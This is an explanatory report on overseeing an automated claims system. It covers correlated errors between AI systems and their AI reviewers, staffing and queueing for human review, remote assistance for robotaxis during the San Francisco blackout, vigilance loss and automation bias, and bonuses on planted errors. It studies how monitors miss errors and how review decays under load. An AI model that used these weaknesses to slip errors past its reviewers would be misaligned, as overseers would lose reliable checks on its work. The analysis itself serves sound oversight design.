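An accurate AI reviewer can still miss many of another system's errors if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the reviewer would decide 95% of claims correctly by itself. If its mistakes were independent of the claims system's, it would miss only about 20 of that system's 400 daily errors. If both models misread the same forms, it might miss 240.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one set of questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design overlapped more, and so did more accurate models,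 even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Upgrading both the system and its AI reviewer might therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder for the reviewer to find.

The claims office can't use the same measure for decisions to pay or refuse, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. It can instead measure how often the AI reviewer approves the system's errors, and compare that with how often the reviewer is wrong on similar claims that the system got right. If the first rate is much higher, that suggests the system and the reviewer share a blind spot.

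Estimating the share of errors that the AI reviewer would clear takes many cases. Suppose the office checks about 700 routed decisions and finds 100 errors, ten of which the AI reviewer would have cleared. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, and at that rate clearing loses money. With 300 errors and the same 10% observed rate, the upper end falls to about 14%. Finding 300 errors would take about 2,150 decisions with carefully established right answers, which is slightly more than a full day's routed cases.

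Asking a model to check its own work several times helps very little. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors in two attempts by the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty attempts were worth about as much as 1.1 independent ones. Errors by two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so adding a second model helps somewhat more. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies on forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

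AI reviewers can cost very little compared with human wages. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two cheap classifiers with three language models on 5,003 judgments about essays, chatbot replies and other texts. One classifier, Jev, made all the judgments for about six cents. The most expensive language model cost 325 times as much, or roughly $20, and was often no more accurate. A claims handler who spent one minute on each judgment would take 83 hours and cost €3,750. However, classifiers may have the same blind spots as language models, even though they are a very different kind of model.

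Rao and Callison-Burch then looked at Jev's most confident mistakes, the ones a clearing arrangement would let through. The language models repeated 96% of them, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. The figures for the other classifier were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated most of the confident errors. Using a classifier first and sending only its uncertain cases to a language model often halved the cost but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model.

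Rule-based checks fail differently from models. A rule that blocks any payment above the policy limit will work however persuasive the claim is, as long as it takes the limit from the policy database. If it relies on a figure that the AI system misread from a badly scanned form, the check will be wrong too. Rules also cover only the problems that somebody foresaw.

Giving the AI reviewer better evidence may help more than changing the model. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in a copy of the workspace, reports the effects to an approving model and restores the old state if the model refuses. This gives the model information that the text of the command may not reveal. On one benchmark, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with this system, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems, including a rule-based checker. In a second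 test, which Wu and colleagues created themselves, the system blocked 1.0% of harmless tasks. They ran each task once, so the exact figures need to be confirmed with repeat runs. The claims office could apply the idea by giving its AI reviewer the original documents instead of the data the claims system extracted from them.

### When people defer to the AI reviewer

Reviewers who can see an AI reviewer's verdict may stop checking for themselves. Suppose the claims office attaches the AI reviewer's verdict and reasons to each of the 2,000 routed decisions, and this cuts a review from six minutes to four. Each day the office saves €3,000 in wages and pays €400 for the AI reviewer, for a net gain of €2,600 if people still check as well as they did before.

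Now suppose they accept every verdict of "no problem", which covers 1,000 decisions and 28 of the errors. Those decisions turn out just as they would have if the AI reviewer had cleared them, but the office has also paid €3,000 for the human reviews. The total gain drops to about €700, even though a person has nominally reviewed every routed decision.

A survey of programmers suggests why this could happen. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of respondents found AI comments incomplete at least half the time, and 28% found them difficult or slow to verify that often. Someone who assumes an incomplete list of problems is complete will stop looking too early. When a comment takes long to verify, a person in a hurry can only accept or ignore it without checking.

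People don't always defer to the AI, though. Programmers rejected most of the CodeRabbit comments they answered, and the MASAI radiologists often decided against recalling women in the highest-risk group. In both cases, accepting the AI's output meant extra work, which gave people a reason to question it. People probably defer most when the AI finds nothing wrong, because they can then move on to the next case. Those are also the cases where an error the AI missed does harm.

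The claims office could hold back the AI's verdict until the human reviewer has recorded a decision, much as the MASAI trial held back the AI's marks on the images, but it would lose most of the two minutes saved per case. It would take less time to hide the verdict on a random tenth of cases and compare how often people catch errors with and without it. If people who see "no problem" almost never catch an error that the AI missed, the office should either keep hiding the verdict or stop paying for those reviews and count the cases as cleared by AI.

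## Setting staff numbers, workload and response times

If people check all the claims office's routed decisions, they must review 2,000 cases in an eight-hour day, or 250 an hour. A reviewer who takes six minutes per case checks ten an hour, so 25 reviewers would be enough if a new case arrived each time one of them finished a case. Cases don't arrive that evenly, so the office needs more than 25 reviewers to give answers quickly, and still more to clear the backlog after a bad day.

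### Why waits rise near full load

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, links the wait to the load, which is the share of reviewers' time that the cases take up. For one reviewer whose cases arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = review time × load / (1 − load)

With six-minute reviews, the average wait before a review starts is 6 minutes at 50% load, 24 minutes at 80%, 54 minutes at 90% and 114 minutes at 95%. Waits grow this way because the reviewer can't save idle minutes for later, so a run of cases leaves a queue that only spare time can clear, and there is hardly any of it near full load.

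Waits are much shorter when a team shares one queue, because a case waits only when everyone is busy. The next table applies the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, to 250 cases an hour.

| Reviewers on shift | Load | Cases that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | All, eventually | Grows without limit |
| 26 | 96% | 78% | 4.7 minutes |
| 28 | 89% | 46% | 55 seconds |
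| 30 | 83% | 25% | 18 seconds |
| 32 | 78% | 13% | 7 seconds |

The waits are short because all the reviewers share one queue. If the office split its 32 reviewers into four specialist teams with equal work, the average wait would rise from seven seconds to about 1.4 minutes. If each reviewer had a personal queue, the average wait would be 21 minutes.

On an ordinary day, 28 reviewers would be enough, since few claimants would notice a one-minute wait. But the office might have underestimated the time per case, and routed cases are harder than average. If each case took seven minutes, the work would keep 29 people fully busy. A team of 28 would then fall further behind every hour, while a team of 32 would cope at 91% load. At ten minutes per case, even 32 would be far too few.

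Including idle time, 32 reviewers cost €11,520 a day. This raises the cost of a review from €4.50 to €5.76 and the break-even chance of error from 4.9% to about 6%. The least doubtful 1,000 of the 2,000 routed decisions have a 6% chance of error, so reviewing them roughly breaks even. The office could recover some of the money by giving reviewers work they can drop at any moment, such as checking a sample of old decisions.

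### What a surge does

Now suppose that referrals double to 500 an hour for two hours. The 32 reviewers can check 320 an hour, so the backlog grows by 180 cases an hour and reaches 360. Referrals then return to 250 an hour, which leaves capacity to clear only 70 cases an hour from the backlog, so clearing it takes just over five hours. A case that arrives when the backlog is largest waits about 68 minutes, and the average wait over the whole seven hours is about 34 minutes, compared with the usual seven seconds.

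Small differences in staffing have a large effect on recovery.

| Reviewers on shift | Backlog after two hours | Working hours to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 480 | 48 |
| 28 | 440 | 15 |
| 30 | 400 | 8 |
| 32 | 360 | 5 |
| 36 | 280 | 2.5 |

With 26 reviewers, a two-hour surge would cause delays for six working days. Managers who looked only at the average number of cases would not see why, because 26 reviewers are enough to handle that number.

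The office could call in 18 more reviewers for the two hours, which would cost €1,620. Or it could accept the 360 least doubtful cases without review, which would cost about €2,080 in extra errors. If the office has to pay the extra reviewers for at least four hours, accepting those cases without review is cheaper.

That comparison holds only if the extra cases resemble the usual ones, and they may not if something like the storm described earlier caused the surge. The office should therefore find out why referrals have risen before deciding to skip any.

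### How many agents one person can supervise

Someone who supervises several AI agents at once faces the same problem, because two agents may need help at the same moment. Research on robots offers a way to estimate how many one person can handle, a number that Olsen and Goodrich call the fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. It depends on the neglect time (N), which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction effort (I), which is roughly how long each intervention takes.

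A robot takes up a share I / (I + N) of the person's time. The fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

fan-out = (I + N) / I = N / I + 1

An agent that runs for 25 minutes and then needs five minutes of help takes up a sixth of a person's time, so the fan-out is 25/5 + 1 = 6. If the person also has to wait five minutes during each intervention, perhaps for a test to finish, and can't help another agent in that time, each intervention takes ten minutes and the fan-out falls to 25/10 + 1 = 3.5.

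These figures are upper limits because they leave the person no spare time and assume no two agents need help at once. In the next table, agents still run for an average of 25 minutes and need an average of five minutes of help, but both times vary at random.

| Agents per person | Person's time taken up | Average wait for help | Agents running at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 2 minutes | 2.4 |
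| 4 | 60% | 3 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 13 minutes | 4.6 |

Five of the six agents would be running at any moment with perfect timing, but only four are with random timing, and adding two more agents then gains little. An organisation that pays for agents by the hour might do best with four per person.

Olsen and Goodrich also warn that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. Neglect time ends when performance drops below an acceptable level, which may be long before the robot stops or asks for help. An agent that runs for 25 minutes but goes wrong after ten has a neglect time of ten, so its fan-out is 3 rather than 6. A longer neglect time does not always mean a better agent, since a slower agent can have one simply because it gets less done.

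Interaction effort is hard to observe, since most of it is reading and thinking. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* calculates it from measurements of the other quantities in the formula. Suppose a person keeps four agents working and each runs for 25 minutes between interventions. The formula gives an interaction effort of 25/3, or about eight minutes. If the software recorded only five minutes of typing and clicking, the person probably spent the other three working out what the agent had done.

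There is still little evidence on how often agents need human help with long tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes these as tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which an agent might finish much sooner.

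Neither version is enough to calculate a fan-out, which requires the number and length of the interventions. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, which may have needed more help. It does suggest that if an organisation starts several such tasks in the morning, some will interrupt staff during the day.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Waymo uses a small team to support a large fleet of driverless taxis. The cars drive themselves but can request advice from a remote assistant, such as how to get around an obstacle. In February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per assistant. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so on average less than two minutes of assistants' on-duty time was available per ride.

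The assistants wait in a shared pool rather than each watching 43 cars, and the software matches each request with a free assistant who has the right certification. In letters to the US senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026) and six other companies describe how they organise this work. Waymo reports in its letter that assistants usually answer requests in "a matter of seconds", and that the car resolves most questions before the assistant replies.

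A ratio of 43 cars to one assistant could be generous or reckless, depending on how often cars ask for help. If each request took one minute, the fan-out formula would require each car to go at least 42 minutes between requests. If that interval fell to ten minutes, one assistant could support only 11 cars, and 3,000 cars would need more than 270 assistants. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants step in, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

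On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that this is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the requests for confirmation came in a spike, and the backlog caused delays that added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area.

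SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts more than 1,500 Waymo cars that stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The surge also slowed the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach Waymo.

It isn't clear how many of the 1,500 cars stalled because they were waiting for an answer. But if all 1,500 had sent requests at once, 70 assistants with nothing else to do would have needed about 21 minutes to answer them, even at one minute per request. A car that waits that long at a junction also blocks others. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking one another, so assistants may have to free them in a particular order, which is hard to do in a system that treats each car as a separate case.

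Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. But the software contributed by generating the requests. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it responded to the blackout by giving cars information about power cuts so that they would send fewer requests. This was probably cheaper than hiring enough assistants for the next blackout. It also removes a human check in unusual conditions, so it is an improvement only if the cars can handle dark signals alone.

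Waymo also told the city that it had given hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most important problems first. It would not say when its capacity would increase. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode shows a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance.

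Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, tracks in real time how busy its assistants are, according to its letter. When they are too busy, it can bring in more of them, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis works even when no extra staff can be found, because fewer robotaxis make fewer requests. Other organisations could copy this method. The claims office, for example, could have its AI system process fewer claims an hour until the reviewers catch up.

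Any organisation that sets a target for response times also needs one for accuracy, because reviewers can otherwise meet the time target by checking less. The Markey report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Waymo judges its assistants on both correctness and handling time.

### When output doubles and the reviewers don't

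AI can also raise the volume of work permanently, unlike a power cut, which ends within days. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double the number of program changes each engineer completed.

The company reached the goal after ten months. Active developers proposed an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Because the number of developers also grew, the total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review, and the typical change was longer.

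| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Proposed changes that the company accepted | 91% | 85% |

The percentages understate the increase in code added without human review, because the total number of changes also tripled. For every 100 changes in the earlier period, there were about 310 in the later one, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so reviewers did not do less work in total. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

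He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may be because many of the lost reviews had never caught much. However, reversals are a crude measure that misses security holes, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and some of these problems take longer than a few months to appear. The acceptance rate is an even weaker measure of quality, because the company had made its own checks more lenient.

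The company also had many new code repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its output probably grew more than most firms' would. Evidence from other projects is mixed. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merged almost no changes without review, whether people or agents had written them, and the unreviewed share of agents' changes was falling. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code. So a project can keep reviewing every change while its reviewers look less closely at each one.

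When volume grows faster than staff, an organisation can let cases wait longer, check each one less thoroughly or check fewer of them. All three happened to some extent at the software company, where AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for what share of changes people review and how thoroughly, as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. The claims office could add a rule that the AI system may take on a new type of claim only when there are enough reviewers for the cases it will refer.

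### Breaks and shifts

Long periods of checking can reduce attention, so an organisation may limit how long reviewers work without a break. Such limits add to the number of people it needs. The companies that wrote to Markey have made very different choices:

- May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus a 30-minute lunch.
- Tesla's assistants typically do 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch, and work at most five days in a row.
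- Aurora uses 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week, and tells assistants to leave their workstations during breaks.
- Waymo's shifts are typically nine hours, and an assistant who feels tired can log out at any time while the software reassigns the work.

These three-day, five-day and nine-hour patterns can't all be equally good for attention, but the companies give no figures on how accuracy changes during a shift. The work also differs, and requests that take seconds, with pauses in between, are probably less tiring than a steady stream of difficult claims.

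May Mobility's rule would require the claims office to have 37 reviewers on shift to keep 32 working at any time. A stricter rule of ten minutes away from the screen after every 20 minutes of checking would require 48. The office would need to employ still more people to cover holidays, illness and training.

| | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| Fully busy with 250 cases an hour | 25 |
| At work, with a load of 78% | 32 |
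| On shift, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked | 37 |
| Employed, if each works 220 of the year's 260 weekdays | 44 |

An office that divided its cases by the number a reviewer can check would hire 25 people and need 44.

The breaks are worth their cost only if they help reviewers catch enough additional errors. The routed cases contain 280 errors a day, so each percentage point added to the detection rate is worth €420 a day. The five extra reviewers under May Mobility's rule cost €1,800 a day, and breaks would cover that cost if they raised the detection rate by at least 4.3 points, for example from 76% to 80.3%. The stricter rule costs €5,760 a day and would have to raise the rate by almost 14 points. It would cost much less if reviewers spent the ten minutes on other useful work, such as phoning claimants.

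At 78% load, reviewers have about 13 spare minutes an hour, but that time can't replace these breaks. It comes in short, unpredictable gaps and disappears during a surge, when reviewers most need a rest.

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one position around the clock takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping 70 assistants on duty at all times therefore requires at least 294 employees. Some of Waymo's shifts also overlap by an hour, which adds staff hours but avoids a gap when one team hands over to the next.

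### When nobody answers

Some requests will go unanswered for too long however many reviewers there are, so the organisation has to decide beforehand what the AI system does when that happens.

| Default | Where it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the action | Waiting does little harm | People who need a quick decision don't get one |
| Go ahead | A mistake is cheap and someone can undo it | A surge turns review into automatic approval |
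| Take a smaller step | Part of the action is safe and meets the urgent need | Someone has to design the smaller step in advance |
| Move to a safe state and stop | The system controls a machine | The stopped machine gets in the way |

Driverless vehicles mostly use the last default. If no assistant responds, Aurora's trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Motional's cars stay stopped in a low-risk position, and the company may send someone to help in person. The Markey report notes that this works only if the vehicle can reach a safe place without advice, even though it may have asked because it was confused.

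The San Francisco blackout also showed that cars that stop and wait by default can block ambulances when hundreds do it at once, though a single stopped car is only a nuisance. An organisation should therefore test what happens when all its systems use their default at once, as well as when only one does.

For office work, the most tempting default is to let an action go ahead after a time limit, which selects cases by how long they have waited and ignores their risk. If the claims office let 360 average routed cases through this way during the surge, the missed reviews would cost it about €5,580. Letting through the 360 least doubtful cases instead would shorten the queue equally and cost €2,080.

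The office could also use different defaults for payments and refusals. If the AI system recommends refusing a claim and nobody checks the decision in time, the claim can stay open, since a late refusal does the claimant less harm than a wrong one. If it recommends paying €1,500 for urgent repairs, it could pay the first €200 immediately, within the limit that already applies to its agents, and hold the rest for a reviewer. The claimant could then start on the repairs, and a mistake would cost the office at most €200 before someone looked at it.

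## Keeping reviewers attentive when errors are rare

The claims office's savings depend on reviewers catching 80% of the errors they see. Suppose that after a few months they catch only 50%. Managers would see no change in the queue or the payroll, but reviewers would correct only 140 of the 280 errors in each day's 2,000 routed decisions, down from 224. Their time would still cost €9,000 a day, so the cost per error caught would rise from €40 to €64, and the daily gain from routing would fall from €22,020 to €9,420.

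Research suggests that reviewers miss rare errors for three separate reasons: their attention falls during long periods of watching, they overlook things that rarely appear, and they stop checking a system that is usually right. A rest may restore attention but won't make reviewers more suspicious of a system they trust, so the office needs to know which problem it has.

### Attention falls over time

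The psychologist N. H. Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of vigilance in 1948. In one task, people watched a clock-like dial for an occasional double step of the pointer. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that performance reliably declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on results reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay close attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also made the decline much smaller. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes on a monotonous task.

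Researchers still disagree about why detection rates fall. People may get worse at telling a target from everything else, they may want stronger evidence before they report one, or they may stop looking for a while. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn that a falling detection rate alone can't show whether people have become less sensitive to targets or adopted a stricter standard of evidence. False alarms help distinguish these two, because someone who wants stronger evidence also raises fewer of them.

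*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that motivation and effort explain much of the decline in vigilance over time. If so, a reviewer late in a shift may still notice something odd but be less willing to act on it. Feedback or pay might then help, in addition to rest.

These experiments mostly used brief signals that people missed if they looked away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image, by contrast, stays on screen until the reader moves on. The vigilance findings therefore apply most directly to someone monitoring a running agent. A claims handler reads one file after another at their own pace, so the rarity of errors may matter more.

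### People miss what they rarely find

Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss cancers because they are rare. Over nine months they mixed 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an urban hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, so half the cases they saw had cancer.

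Radiologists missed a much higher share of the same cancers during normal work than in a special session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts the miss rate in normal work as high as 30%. The rarity of cancer in normal work may explain only part of the difference, since radiologists might also read more carefully in a special session.

Laboratory studies also find that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* gives one explanation, that people who seldom find anything give up each search too early. The effect also grows the longer people work on the task, according to *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements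 predict behavioural errors before they occur*.

Unlike some other studies, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy. All of this research concerns images, so the same percentages may not hold for claim files.

If the effect carries over, routing has a benefit that the earlier cost calculation left out, because it raises the share of wrong decisions among those reviewers see. That share is 4% when they see every decision and 14% when they see only the routed ones. An AI reviewer that cleared half the routed cases and wrongly passed 10% of the errors would raise it to about 25% in the cases left for people. A claims system that made a tenth as many errors would instead lower the share among routed decisions from 14% to 1.4%.

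### People rely on a system that is usually right

Reviewers can rely too much on AI even when they are fresh and errors are fairly common. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. He knew the right answers because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills.

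He randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and had eight practice cases with it. The table covers the last 32 applications, on which they got no feedback. The figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without one plus the estimated effect of that AI.

| Help | Followed the AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
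|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| AI with 75% accuracy | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| AI with 85% accuracy | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| AI with 100% accuracy | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI followed it more often and spent less time than those with the 75% accurate AI, but their decisions were no more accurate. Dell'Acqua concludes that an AI that is too good can make people "fall asleep at the wheel". But recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the difference seems to come from the 75% AI making people more careful rather than the 85% AI making them careless.

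The evidence that the worse AI led to better decisions is weak. The one-point gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, but still borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also notes that the instructions described the two systems differently. Recruiters were told that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have changed behaviour more than the percentages did.

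Collins makes a more basic objection. The recruiters using the 85% accurate AI were right only 74% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its recommendations.

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which several hundred radiologists did no better on average with an AI tool than without it, although the tool alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight and didn't account for how often those predictions were based on the same information they were using.

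Inexperienced people seem especially easy to mislead. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which the share of correct ratings by inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8% under the influence of AI suggestions. A reviewer can also trust a system too much in one case and too little in the next.

### Recent tests with AI outputs

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, failed visibly or left a silent defect. Those who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others had the evidence but misread it. More attention would not necessarily have helped those who misread the evidence.

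Doctors also caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, according to a 2025 study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Omissions were about as hard to catch as objective mistakes.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI assessments of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If reviewers at the claims office corrected 44% of wrong decisions and wrongly changed 10% of correct ones, the break-even chance of error would rise from 4.9% to about 24%. Only the 500 lowest-confidence decisions would be worth reviewing.

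About a quarter of the ratings in the EduPanel test concerned planted errors, a much higher share than in most real work. People who see far fewer errors might do worse.

### Why paying for accuracy becomes expensive

An employer could try to sustain reviewers' effort by paying them for correct results. But Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that the better the AI, the more it costs to motivate someone to check it. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a firm might therefore delay a good AI system, use it without review and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

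In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which the employer cannot observe. More effort makes the reviewer more likely to catch an error but is more burdensome. In a simple case, a reviewer who exerts effort e catches a share e of the errors and bears an effort cost of e²/2.

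Suppose the employer pays R for each case that ends up correct. A case ends up correct if the AI was right or the reviewer caught the error, so the reviewer expects to gain

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

Suppose a reviewer who puts in effort e catches a fraction e of the AI's errors and earns a reward R for each one caught. If the AI is wrong with probability p, a little more effort raises the expected reward at the rate Rp and the cost of effort at the rate e, so the reviewer stops at e = Rp. To get the reviewer to catch 80% of errors, the employer must set R = 0.8/p, which is 20 when the AI is wrong 4% of the time and 200 when it is wrong 0.4% of the time.

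The reward is so high because most of it pays for the AI's work. At a 4% error rate, a reviewer who does nothing still earns it in 96% of cases. Careful checking costs the reviewer 0.32 per case, but the employer pays almost 20.

Yin and colleagues prove two results about this growth:

- If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct cases and reviewers care only about average pay, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p.
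- If pay depends on accuracy in any other way that never penalises a correct answer, it must still grow without limit, though the proven minimum may rise only as fast as the logarithm of 1/p.

The second result covers bonuses for reaching an overall accuracy target, random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with colleagues. Spot checks fail because a reviewer who accepts all the AI's answers will pass nearly all of them. But the minimum cost grows only logarithmically as errors become rarer. For reviewers who care only about average pay, it rises by a factor of about 1.7 when the error rate falls tenfold, from 4% to 0.4%. The theorem doesn't show that any scheme can achieve this minimum.

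Both results assume that pay cannot fall below zero. An employer that could fine a reviewer heavily for each missed error would not face the same cost, but few people would accept a job on those terms.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) argue in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only a little easier, so firms may stop paying for care and offer cheaper, narrower jobs.

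Buying a worse AI system would be a poor way for the claims office to keep reviewers attentive. Suppose that with twice as many errors, reviewers detected 80% of the errors they saw instead of 50%. If the same share of errors reached them, they would correct 448 of 800 errors and leave 352. With the better system, less attentive reviewers would leave 260 of 400.

### Bonuses on planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors with known right answers in a small share of cases and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. A reviewer who accepts everything earns no bonus, however good the AI is.

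If the share of planted cases is ρ and the bonus is b, a reviewer who cares only about average pay chooses e = ρb. This doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, so a bonus of 40 on 2% of cases gives 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 at either error rate.

| | AI wrong in 4% of cases | AI wrong in 0.4% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reward needed for each correct case | 20 | 200 |
| Expected payment per case | 19.84 | 199.84 |
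| Bonus needed for each planted error caught | 40 | 40 |
| Expected bonus per case | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Suppose one unit in the model is worth €1 at the claims office. About 40 planted cases a day would make up 2% of the reviewers' work. The reviewers would catch 32 of these and earn €1,280 in bonuses, and reviewing all 40 would cost another €180. The total of €1,460 a day is much less than the €12,600 a day that the office loses when detection falls from 80% to 50%.

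Paying reviewers for accuracy would cost far more than paying bonuses on planted errors. Since 14% of routed decisions are wrong, the office would have to pay €5.71 for each correct case, or about €11,100 a day. If the AI made a tenth as many errors, the daily cost would rise to about €114,000, while the bonuses would still cost €1,280.

The office could instead pay reviewers a bounty for each real error they correct. In the same simple model, this also costs 0.64 per case on average. But as the error rate falls from 4% to 0.4%, the bounty has to rise from 20 to 200, and reviewers earn it less often. Reviewers who prefer a steady income would value such a rare bounty at less than its average payout. Someone would also have to verify every claimed correction.

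### Where the bonus scheme could fail

The scheme works only if reviewers have to check a case to find out whether it contains a planted error. Suppose they recognise half the planted errors at a glance, perhaps because the dates are old. They earn those bonuses without effort, so only the other half gives them a reason to check, and effort falls from 0.8 to 0.4. They then catch 70% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, so the scheme appears to work much better than it does.

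Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of planted errors. An employer can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce mistakes that look unnatural. It can also reuse real AI errors that reviewers have corrected, which look natural but are in limited supply. Mixing the two makes it harder for reviewers to tell which errors were planted. The claims office would also have to update the dates on old cases and keep them away from people who had already seen them, and its software would have to stop any planted decision from reaching a claimant.

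Reviewers also need to know the rules. If they believe that only 1% of cases contain planted errors when the true share is 2%, they will again choose an effort of 0.4. Secret tests might measure performance, but they can't motivate reviewers. The office should therefore announce the share and the bonus, but not which cases contain planted errors.

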